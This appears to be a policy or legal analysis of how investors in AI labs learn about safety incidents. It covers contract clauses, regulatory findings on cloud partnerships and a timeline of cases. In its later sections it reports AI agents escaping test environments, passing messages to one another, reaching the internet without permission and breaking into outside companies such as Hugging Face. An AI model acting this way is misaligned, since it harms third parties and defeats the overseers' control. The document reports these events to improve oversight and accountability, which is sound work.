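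The court did not decide in *Juul* whether such a waiver is valid, according to the law review article *Stealth Governance* (2022). The article found that these waivers appear to be common despite doubts about their validity. Morrison Foerster's *Ask a MoFo* summarises the case for enforcing them. Delaware lets people waive other important rights, even constitutional ones, and a waiver that a stockholder signs in a private contract differs from one that a company writes into its own charter. The court has enforced a waiver against members of a limited liability company, a form of business that depends more heavily on contract. In that ruling, however, it noted some support for the view that Section 220 rights are mandatory in corporations, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Bengson v. Elevate RCM Holdings, LLC*.

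More recent decisions have reached different results. In the case about the November 2025 demand, the court found that a waiver in a stock-option agreement did not bar inspection. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Bernstein v. MyJoVE Corp* (2026), a stockholder who had sold shares back to the company lost the right to inspect because of a release in the sale agreement. *Bernstein* does not resolve whether an investor can give up the right years in advance, because that release settled claims as part of a sale. An investor who may want to use Section 220 should ask to delete the waiver before signing, because a court might enforce it.

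### Questions and warranties before investing

Investors have the most leverage before they invest. They can make the investment conditional on the lab answering their questions, and no confidentiality exception or waiver binds them yet. The lab may refuse to answer, but investors learn more from a refusal than from ordinary silence. If they put the same question to several labs and only one declines to answer, they have some reason to think worse of that lab.

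Specific questions are harder to answer vaguely. An investor could ask:

- In the past two years, has any model entered an outside system without permission? List every case, including those you judged harmless.
- May our expert pick 20 tests at random from your full list and read the original results?
- Did anyone responsible for safety object in writing to any of your last three releases, and what did you do about it?
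- How many people work on security and safety testing now, and how many did a year ago?

Random selection stops the lab from showing only its best results, but the expert would still see only the tests the lab decided to run.

The investor can then ask the lab to put its most important answers in the share purchase agreement as warranties, which are statements of fact for which the buyer can claim compensation if they turn out to be false. For example, the lab could warrant that no model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in the past two years, except for cases listed in an attached schedule. A lab that had been through the example incident would have to list it or make a false statement. Unlike Milgrom's buyers, the investor cannot verify that the list is complete, but can claim compensation if the lab left out an incident.

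The lab's lawyers will probably want to add the words "to the company's knowledge" to the warranty. Investors should then ask whose knowledge counts. If the definition covers only the chief executive and the finance chief, the warranty may be true even when the whole security team knows about an incident. The definition should include the heads of safety, security and model testing.

Even a well-drafted warranty covers only the facts on the day the parties sign or complete the deal, so an incident a week later does not breach it. An investor who wants to hear about later incidents needs a contract that requires ongoing reporting.

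### A draft safety reporting clause

The outline below could go into an investors' rights agreement or a side letter (a separate agreement with one investor). The idea of prompt notice comes from the model agreement's anti-bribery clause.

| Term | Outline |
|---|---|
| Events | A model enters an outside system without permission; an outsider gains access to the lab's models, code or customer data; a model causes serious harm or comes close to it; the lab departs from its safety framework, or releases a model over a written objection from its head of safety |
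| Deadline | A short notice within five business days after a senior safety or security employee learns of the event, and a full report within 45 days. Every quarter, a statement that lists all such events or confirms that there were none |
| Recipient | Notices and quarterly statements go to a named person at each major investor. Full reports go to an independent expert whom the investors appoint together |
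| Detail | What happened and when, how the lab found out, what it changed, whether the same weakness exists elsewhere, and whether the lab has told the people affected. No model code, customer names or instructions for repeating an attack |
| Remedy | If a report is late or missing, an outside review at the lab's expense and a right to hold back later instalments of the investment. If a report is deliberately false, a right to sell the shares back at the price paid |

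The quarterly statement may be the most valuable part because someone at the lab has to sign it even when there is nothing to report, so a lab that hid an incident would have to lie. The clause should state that it applies despite the confidentiality exception to the inspection right. Otherwise, the lab could use that exception to leave the reports empty.

A remedy has to hurt the lab more than the investor. Withholding money does this if the investor is paying in stages, as some large backers do. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. An investor that has already paid in full would have to rely on the outside review and the right to sell back its shares, which is worth little if the lab has run out of money.

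An investor can also lose its information rights in a later funding round. Under the NVCA model, the company can change or cancel the major investors' information rights with the consent of holders of a majority of the major investors' shares. A few large funds that wanted to please the lab could therefore let it remove the clause for everyone. But if a provision names a particular investor, the company cannot change how it applies to that investor without the investor's consent. An investor that cares about safety reports therefore has reason to insist on being named in the clause.

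### Objections to the clause

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. A lab that spends billions of dollars on computing power can afford to write a few incident reports, and a careful one should already keep the records. Defining which incidents to report is harder. Models do odd things in tests every day, so a loose definition of "comes close to serious harm" would overwhelm investors with trivial notices, while a narrow one would let the lab leave out awkward cases.

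Leaks are a more serious risk, because many people would receive the notices. Six investors co-led Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, and many others took part. Some funds back rival labs. Coatue, one of the six, was also preparing to invest in OpenAI by October. The NVCA model's usual ban on sharing information with competitors may not help, because its definition of a competitor leaves out financial firms that own less than 20% of a rival and cannot appoint any of the rival's directors. Sending the full reports to one expert would reduce the risk. A short notice could still reveal that a lab has an unfixed weakness, so the lab should be able to delay the notice briefly while it fixes the weakness.

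Legal exposure could make labs less candid in these reports. A person harmed by a model might obtain the reports in a lawsuit and use them as evidence that the lab knew of a danger. Lawyers would then edit every sentence, and staff might stop recording near misses at all. The lab would know less about its own problems, which is worse for safety than an investor knowing less. The clause can be limited to facts and exclude judgements about fault, but this would not remove the risk. Investors take on some legal risk too. A fund that knew of a serious unpublished incident could face a fraud claim if it sold its shares to a buyer who did not know, so some funds may prefer not to be told.

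The biggest obstacle is investors' lack of bargaining power. In an oversubscribed round, where investors offer more money than the lab wants, the lab can turn away anyone who asks for unusual terms. A lab with large cash reserves also has little need for any single fund's money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

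Acting together would help investors, and they already share advisers. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer represented the lead investors in Anthropic's $65 billion round, so it could have made the request for all of them. OpenAI's investors may be in a stronger position now, because OpenAI needs money more than Anthropic does and has had to lower its fundraising target.

Asking for the clause could be informative even if the lab refuses. The clause is a small burden for a careful lab but could be a large one for a careless lab, so willingness to sign is better evidence of careful practice than a well-written safety framework. A refusal is only weak evidence of carelessness, because a lab's lawyers may reject any unfamiliar term out of habit. If the lab will accept only part of the clause, the quarterly statement is probably the part to keep, because it is easy to produce and contains little that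 could help an attacker.

### The example incident under each contract

Suppose a fund is a major investor in a private lab and has signed the standard agreement. On a Monday, a model under test gets into another company's computers. The lab finds out on Wednesday and fixes the fault by the following Monday. The fund will probably never find out. The incident won't show up in the next quarterly accounts, because the repair cost almost nothing. The fund could ask the lab's officers about incidents, but it has no reason to ask that week, and the lab could call the answer confidential. An observer would hear of the incident only if it reached the board and the company let the observer stay in the room. The fund has waived its Section 220 rights. Even without the waiver, it would have no leak to base a suspicion on, and there might be no board minutes on the subject to inspect.

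With the new clause, the five business days start when the head of security learns of the break-in on Wednesday. The fund gets a short notice by the following Wednesday, nine days after the break-in and two days after the repair. Within 45 days the investors' expert has the full report and can ask whether other tests rely on the same barrier, and why the lab took two days to notice the break-in. If the answers are poor, the fund can press for changes or reconsider taking part in the next funding round. The fund is still not allowed to warn the other company, so the report has to state whether the lab has done so.

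The clause fails if no one senior learns of the break-in. An engineer might mistake it for a glitch, fix the problem and not report it. The deadline would then never start to run, and the lab would unknowingly sign a false quarterly statement. The clause would also lapse, along with the fund's other information rights, once the lab listed its shares. The fund would then have to rely on what the lab told the whole market.

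## Which investors see more than others

A fund on standard terms would probably never hear of the example incident, but a cloud company with a stake in the same lab might hear of it within days. Labs train and test many of their models on computers owned by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These strategic investors also sell the models to their own customers, and their engineers regularly meet the labs' engineers.

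### What competition regulators found

The best evidence of what the cloud companies can see comes from competition regulators, who can demand private documents. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded such documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC's staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on what the companies handed over by September 2024. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. To protect trade secrets, the staff usually wrote only that "at least one" company had a certain kind of access, so readers often cannot tell which.

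The cloud companies had direct access to the specifications of leading models and to the labs' methods of developing, testing and deploying them. In at least one partnership, the companies exchanged employees, who could spend most of their time with the other company. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. At least one lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, so the partner had to know about the release beforehand.

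The FTC staff were studying competition, and their findings show that a lot of technical information reached the cloud companies, but not whether safety records did too. The clearest sign of a channel meant for safety is a spokesperson's statement from July 2024, when Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. The spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information, and that regular meetings with stakeholders would help them work together on safety and security.

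The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships to decide whether any amounted to a merger. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Senior people at the two companies were in regular contact. Under their intellectual-property terms, OpenAI also had to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the CMA blacked out what they were.

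Google had less influence over Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google had no votes and no board seat, but a side letter let it consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The two companies were often in contact, mostly about the technical side of supplying computing power and selling Anthropic's models. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Amazon also acquired "certain rights" over Anthropic's business.

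Other investors may not know that such rights exist. Google and Anthropic signed the first version of their side letter in October 2022. The CMA learned of the rights in that letter only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

### The partnerships in December 2026

Microsoft's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. In *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, Pritchard (2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27% and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's at 26%, and notes that the foundation, not Microsoft, appoints the board. The companies announced at the time that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and to its confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest. The research rights covered models intended only for internal use, like the one in the example incident. However, rights to use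 the technology do not in themselves entitle Microsoft to be told what went wrong with it.

The two companies have since loosened their ties. By June 2026, revised terms left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). In July, Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). This need not reduce what Microsoft sees, but it lets other cloud companies see more. Amazon is an obvious candidate. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July, for a stake of about 5%.

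Strategic partners are the main holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic says these shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The holders who know most about the company therefore cannot vote these shares, and selling them would generally give the vote to someone without that inside knowledge.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic. It also holds notes that can convert into about 1.5 billion more shares, and without a cap on conversion it would own 23.6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*. Nvidia paid $10 billion for 0.91% of Anthropic at the listing. Microsoft bought $1 billion of stock, far less than the $47.2 billion or more that Anthropic owes it through June 2033. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

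### Contracts, technical work and personal contact

Contracts are the most dependable of a strategic investor's three sources of information, because the lab has to honour them even when the news is bad. An investor with a right to a model's specifications and testing methods could learn its test results and how its safeguards work. Financial reports could show the safety budget, but only if the lab lists it separately. Commercial contracts commonly require each side to report security breaches that affect the other's data, but such a clause would not cover the example incident, in which the model broke into an unrelated company.

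Day-to-day technical work can reveal things that contracts don't cover. A cloud company sees how much computing power a lab uses and may notice strange traffic leaving its machines. It generally doesn't read what customers run on them, so it would not see the test log, but it might hear from the victim. A company that traces a break-in to an internet address will usually complain to the address's owner. If the lab ran its test on rented machines, that owner would be the cloud company, which could then learn of the break-in before the lab did.

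A cloud company that builds a lab's model into its own products has to test it first, and may find ways around the safeguards that the lab missed. Once the model is on sale, the company also hears complaints from its customers and can spot some misuse. This technical work is therefore probably the best source on failed safeguards, and a good one on breaches and incidents that affect shared systems. Any of its engineers who work inside the lab may also notice that the safety team has shrunk, or hear an argument about a launch.

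Nvidia sees less, because it mainly supplies chips. Joint engineering work can show a chip company which workloads a lab plans to run and how efficiently they run. According to the FTC, someone at a cloud company that was designing chips with a lab told colleagues that the partnership gave the company a multi-year "crystal ball" into future computing needs. This information is valuable to a supplier but reveals little about safety.

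The people who manage a company's investments may never learn what its engineers know. An employee who handles complaints about break-ins has no obvious reason to tell the finance department about them. One cloud company has said publicly that different teams handled its investment in a lab and the lab's commitment to buy computing power. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

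Investors are most likely to learn about an objection to a release, or about an incident that nobody has written down, through personal contact. This is also their least reliable source, because executives choose what to mention. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI announced Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, despite its senior contacts.

### Venture funds, small holders and pooled vehicles

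Among financial investors, the leaders of a funding round usually learn the most. They negotiate the terms, question the executives and may get an observer's seat. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia were among the leaders of Anthropic's May 2026 round, according to Gunderson Dettmer. The CMA found that some investors in Anthropic had consultation rights the same as or similar to Google's. A fund with such rights could ask about the safety budget or a disputed release, but it has no engineers working with the lab, so it cannot easily check the answers.

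A small direct shareholder, such as a former employee or a minor fund, may be able to find out little more than how many shares the company has issued. A university that invests through a venture fund depends on what the fund's manager chooses to report.

Many people who think they own part of a private lab have bought into a pooled vehicle instead of the lab itself. This is often a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or partnership that collects money from several investors to buy a single stake. The lab's list of shareholders includes only the SPV. Any information the lab owes is owed to the SPV, and the SPV's investors have rights only against the SPV and its manager. They might be able to inspect the SPV's books, but those would show what it paid for the shares and nothing about the lab's tests.

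Some SPVs own interests in other SPVs, so information passes through several managers, each with their own confidentiality duties. The last SPV in the chain may also not hold a valid stake in the lab. In 2025 OpenAI warned that it would not recognise transfers of its shares that broke its restrictions, including transfers through SPVs. A buyer should therefore ask to see the lab's written consent to the transfer before asking about safety.

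### Employees who own shares

Some employees know more about a lab's safety than any outside investor, but this has little to do with their shares. The engineer who repaired the barrier in the example would know about the incident that week, while a salesperson with the same number of shares might never find out.

Employees receive some information as shareholders. SEC Rule 701 requires a private company that issues more than $10 million of stock to its staff in 12 months to give them financial statements and a description of the risks. These documents don't have to describe individual near misses. At Anthropic, staff other than the founders also get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. These shares give staff some collective influence but no extra information, and Rijo reports that employees lose them if they join a rival.

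Confidentiality agreements generally stop employees from telling other investors what they know. Employees may still report a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, and a company may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop them. Other investors benefit only if the SEC acts or the matter becomes public.

### Foreign state funds

*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that sovereign funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have backed Anthropic. Their size would normally get them good access, but US national-security rules give the funds a reason to refuse it.

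The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can impose conditions on foreign investments and recommend that the president block them. Under a 2018 law, it can review even a small stake in a company that develops critical technology or holds sensitive data on Americans, if the investor gets any of the following:

- a seat on the board, or an observer's seat
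- a part in important decisions about the technology or data
- access to important technical information that is not public.

A fund that wants to avoid a review can give up all three and take only financial information, which the law does not treat as technical.

A lab's lawyers would probably withhold a full report on how a model got past a barrier, because a reader could learn something from it about building or attacking such systems. A short notice that a model had entered another company's computers contains almost no technical knowledge. A state fund could therefore reasonably ask for the short notices in the draft clause and leave the full reports to the investors' expert.

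State funds can also gain information through other projects. The CMA notes that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first funders of Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. An investor in the data centres may learn about OpenAI's computing plans, but it has no particular reason to hear about a failed test.

### Whether partners watch the lab for everyone

Small investors might hope that the large partners will monitor labs for them. Amazon knows more about Anthropic than small investors do and has far more to lose, so it should press the company to be careful, which would benefit every shareholder. Economists call this delegated monitoring and use it to explain why savers rely on banks to monitor borrowers.

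Partners have a lot to lose. At the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's current funding round, Microsoft's 27% stake would be worth about $340 billion. An accident that cut OpenAI's value by a fifth would cost Microsoft almost $70 billion. Microsoft also has some power to act on what it knows, even though it doesn't appoint the board. The CMA found that Microsoft used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims.

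The opposing view is that partners have good reasons to stay silent. If revealing a harmless near miss took 1% off OpenAI's value, Microsoft would lose more than $3 billion on paper. Microsoft also earned $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Nolan reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026.

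A cloud company may also lose less than other shareholders if a lab fails. According to the FTC, someone at one cloud company told colleagues that if its partner ran out of money, the company could resell the partner's computing capacity or use it internally.

The labs have a reason to tell their cloud partners less, because all three cloud companies develop competing models. FTC staff found that one of them saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and another document described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. A lab worried about this may be especially reluctant to share test results that show its model's weaknesses.

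Both views can be right, because a partner can press a lab to fix a fault without telling anyone else. Other shareholders then benefit from the fix but still cannot judge how careful the lab is. Partners have the strongest reason to act on faults that threaten their own customers or machines. They have less reason to object to a hasty release that will bring them revenue, or to worry about harm to people who aren't their customers.

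Amazon's or Google's continued investment is therefore not evidence that a lab is safe. Their decisions about selling the lab's models may be more informative. If a cloud company delayed a new model that other platforms were already selling, or added strict filters of its own, it might have found a problem.

### Legal limits on sharing

A partner that wanted to warn other investors would probably need the lab's permission, because its contracts are likely to require confidentiality. It would also need to consider competition law, which restricts rivals from exchanging commercially sensitive information such as future prices and launch plans. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic could pass such information between them, even by accident. Companies often reduce this risk by confining sensitive material to a few employees who don't work on competing products, but this also means that fewer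 people hear of a problem.

US law also generally bars the same person from serving as a director of two large competing companies. The FTC notes that one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership.

Competition law does not ban safety warnings. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A notice describing how a model escaped from a test, without prices or launch dates, would be similar. A joint decision by several labs to delay releases would carry much more legal risk, but cautious lawyers may advise against both.

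Once a lab has listed its shares, it also has to follow Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), the SEC's rule against selective disclosure. If a senior executive intentionally tells a fund manager something material that is not public, the company has to tell the whole market at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company has to tell the market promptly, usually within 24 hours. Anthropic therefore cannot tell its early backers about a serious incident before it tells everyone else.

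The rule reduces the advantage of strategic investors much less. A company may give material information to someone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential, so Amazon can continue to receive technical information under its contracts. A shareholder who accepts material information on these terms generally cannot trade until it becomes public or goes out of date.

Regulation FD also applies only to material information. If a lab's lawyers decided that the example incident was not material, the lab could tell one shareholder about it without telling the others.

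### Who would hear of the example incident

The estimates below assume that the lab ran the test on a partner's cloud, that investors have only the standard contract terms, and that nobody leaks. As before, the model breaks in on a Monday and the lab notices on Wednesday.

| Holder | How the news might arrive | When, if the lab is private | What changes if the lab is listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company hosting the test | Strange traffic, a complaint from the other company, or a request for help from the lab | Possibly by Tuesday, before the lab knows; its investment team may never hear | It cannot trade on the news if it is material |
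| Cloud company that only sells the lab's models | A technical meeting, if released models have the same weakness | Weeks later, or never | It cannot trade on the news if it is material |
| Chip supplier | A remark during joint engineering work | Probably never | It cannot trade on the news if it is material |
| Lead venture investor | A call from an executive | Within days or weeks if the executive chooses to call; otherwise never | If the news is material, it hears with the public unless it agrees to confidentiality |
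| Small direct holder | No regular channel | Probably never | It hears with the public, if at all |
| Buyer through a pooled vehicle | A letter from the manager, if the manager knows | Probably never | The buyer hears with the public, if at all |
| Employee with shares | Working on the test or the repair, or talking to someone who did | Wednesday for those involved; perhaps never for others | The employee cannot trade on the news if it is material |
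| Foreign state fund | A call from an executive, without technical details | At best, when the lead investor hears; probably never | If the news is material, it hears with the public unless it agrees to confidentiality |
| Public shareholder | A company announcement or a report that the law requires | Does not apply | The shareholder hears only if the lab has to publish the news or chooses to |

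## Cases in which investors learned of safety problems late

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had real incidents like the example, and some can now be dated almost to the day from public information. Readers can usually find out when a problem arose, when people inside the lab knew, and when the public heard, but not when investors heard. An investor such as Microsoft may have known before the public did.

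### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 for being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and he returned four days later, according to TheWrap's *Regulators Probe Whether OpenAI CEO Shuffle Misled Investors*. The public learned of the dismissal from the company's statement. Microsoft, a large investor, heard only shortly beforehand and was surprised. GZERO Media recounts that Microsoft and OpenAI's staff protested, but the board gave no specifics.

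In December 2023, the SEC subpoenaed OpenAI and asked senior officials to preserve documents as part of an inquiry into whether the company had misled investors. The public learned of the inquiry in late February 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it (Bloomberg Government, *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says*, 2024). The SEC declined to comment (BusinessLIVE, *US SEC probes whether OpenAI investors were misled*, 2024). The SEC does not normally announce that it has dropped an inquiry, so investors could not tell from its silence whether anyone had misled them.

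The reasons for Altman's dismissal emerged gradually. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or statements to investors. Two months later Helen Toner, a director who had voted for the dismissal, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who had also voted for it, testified in a lawsuit about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of lying to fellow directors. Outsiders still cannot tell how much the dispute had to do with safety. If Toner is right, even a seat on the board did not guarantee accurate information about it.

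In the case with the longest delay, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions. According to the *New York Times*, executives had told the staff and the board by April 2023 but had not told the police or the public. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The public learned of the theft about 15 months after the staff, when the newspaper reported it on 4 July 2024. Some shareholders knew from the start because they were employees, but it is not publicly known whether executives also told Microsoft or any of the funds.

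Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, had warned the board in writing that OpenAI's security was too weak. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. OpenAI later denied firing him because of the warning. Aschenbrenner alluded to the theft on a podcast in June, a month before the newspaper story.

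Former staff had a strong reason to keep quiet. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and claimed not to have known about the clause that allowed it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the promise.

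Investors may well have known about these agreements. Lawyers who check a company before a funding round usually ask for its standard employment contracts and share documents, so a careful fund could have read the terms a year or more before Vox did. A fund that had read them should have realised that it could infer almost nothing from the silence of OpenAI's former staff.

At the start of July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair asking for an investigation into OpenAI's agreements with its staff, the *Washington Post* reported on 13 July. They alleged that OpenAI had required employees to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit terms.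 The SEC keeps such complaints confidential, so the outcome may be as hard for investors to learn as that of the 2023 inquiry.

### Break-ins during testing in 2026

In July 2026 an incident like the example happened on a much larger scale. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents running on those models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert.

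- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. It repaired the affected system and resumed testing.
- **10 July:** Agents found login details for Hugging Face accounts, and over the next few days they broke into the company's servers.
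- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a full technical report.

OpenAI went public about a day after it made the connection, but about eight weeks after staff noticed the first signs. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. If an investor had asked OpenAI's executives on 17 July whether the Hugging Face attacker was one of their models, they could sincerely have said they had no reason to think so.

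OpenAI was dealing with investors throughout this period. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a possible stock-market listing in June. Amazon completed its investment in OpenAI by the end of July. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI warned Amazon before 21 July, or whether any of OpenAI's cloud partners had noticed something themselves.

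In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, states that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters to an investor because OpenAI's monitoring worked, although late, in the first account, but failed in the second, leaving OpenAI dependent on its victim to report the attack.

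The same lawsuit brought out the California Attorney General's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigation. These are allegations, and the number alone gives little indication of how severe the incidents were. On 28 July, OpenAI had said that its review had found a few other cases in which models used exposed login details, but nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. An investor would want to see the full list of incidents, with dates and consequences.

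OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

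For about three months, it seems that neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the test environment knew about the incidents. During those months Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors, and on 1 June it sent the SEC a draft registration statement (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic had warranted in the May funding round that no model had entered an outside system, the warranty would have been false without anyone realising. If the lawyers had added "to the company's knowledge", it would have been true, and investors would have had no claim. By October, when Anthropic published its registration statement, it knew about the incidents and could describe them to buyers.

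Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to a misconfigured test environment, because the models had been told they had no internet access. It also says the newest of the three models stopped when it identified its target as real. This is the company's own assessment. When Anthropic published it, the company was arranging a review by METR, an independent evaluator. It has not named the organisations.

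One victim's announcement led to disclosures about several labs within weeks. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's own tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### Staff who left in September and October 2026

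Jacob Coxon announced a resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, not that it was fake.

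Coxon left two months before any of the equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and so gave up shares that might have been worth a lot. This is strong evidence that Coxon was sincere, but not that the warning was right. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the dangers. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed Coxon and put the risk that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, while calling the risk from current models low (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

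Unlike the other cases, Coxon's resignation involved no hidden incident. Investors learned that some of Anthropic's researchers thought the company was moving dangerously fast. They had more than two months to consider this before the shares began trading, and the price still rose on the first day. They may have judged that the warning was wrong, that the harm would fall mostly on other people, or that the shares were cheap.

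OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October, is harder to judge. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was reviewing the incident from outside. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes. OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

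The three researchers published a joint letter on 8 October, and each also gave an individual account (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said OpenAI stated orally that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and objected that "Talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's complaint was about access to an executive's email, which Wang said the company had granted for recruiting and then failed to remove when asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

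OpenAI said on 9 October that its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose details. All three had spoken publicly about AI risk in September, but Tech Times UK found no reporting that tied those comments to the dismissals.

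Both sides could be partly right, since people can break a rule on handling documents while doing useful safety work. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict its access. An investor who cannot settle the dispute can still ask OpenAI whether METR's access has changed since September and who METR's contact is now. OpenAI could answer both questions fairly easily.

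### How long the news took

The table measures the delay from when insiders knew until the public did. For investors with private access the delay may have been shorter.

| Case | When it happened | When insiders knew | When the public learned | Delay | First public channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | 17 November 2023 | Directors knew beforehand | 17 November 2023 | None for the event; the full reasons are still unpublished | Company statement |
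| SEC inquiry into OpenAI | December 2023 | December 2023 | Late February 2024 | 2–3 months | Press |
| Theft from OpenAI's messaging system | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | About 15 months | Press |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Powers in documents from April 2023 | April 2023 at the latest | 17 May 2024 | At least 13 months | Press |
| Complaint to the SEC about OpenAI | By early July 2024 | The complainants knew at once | 13 July 2024 | About two weeks | Press |
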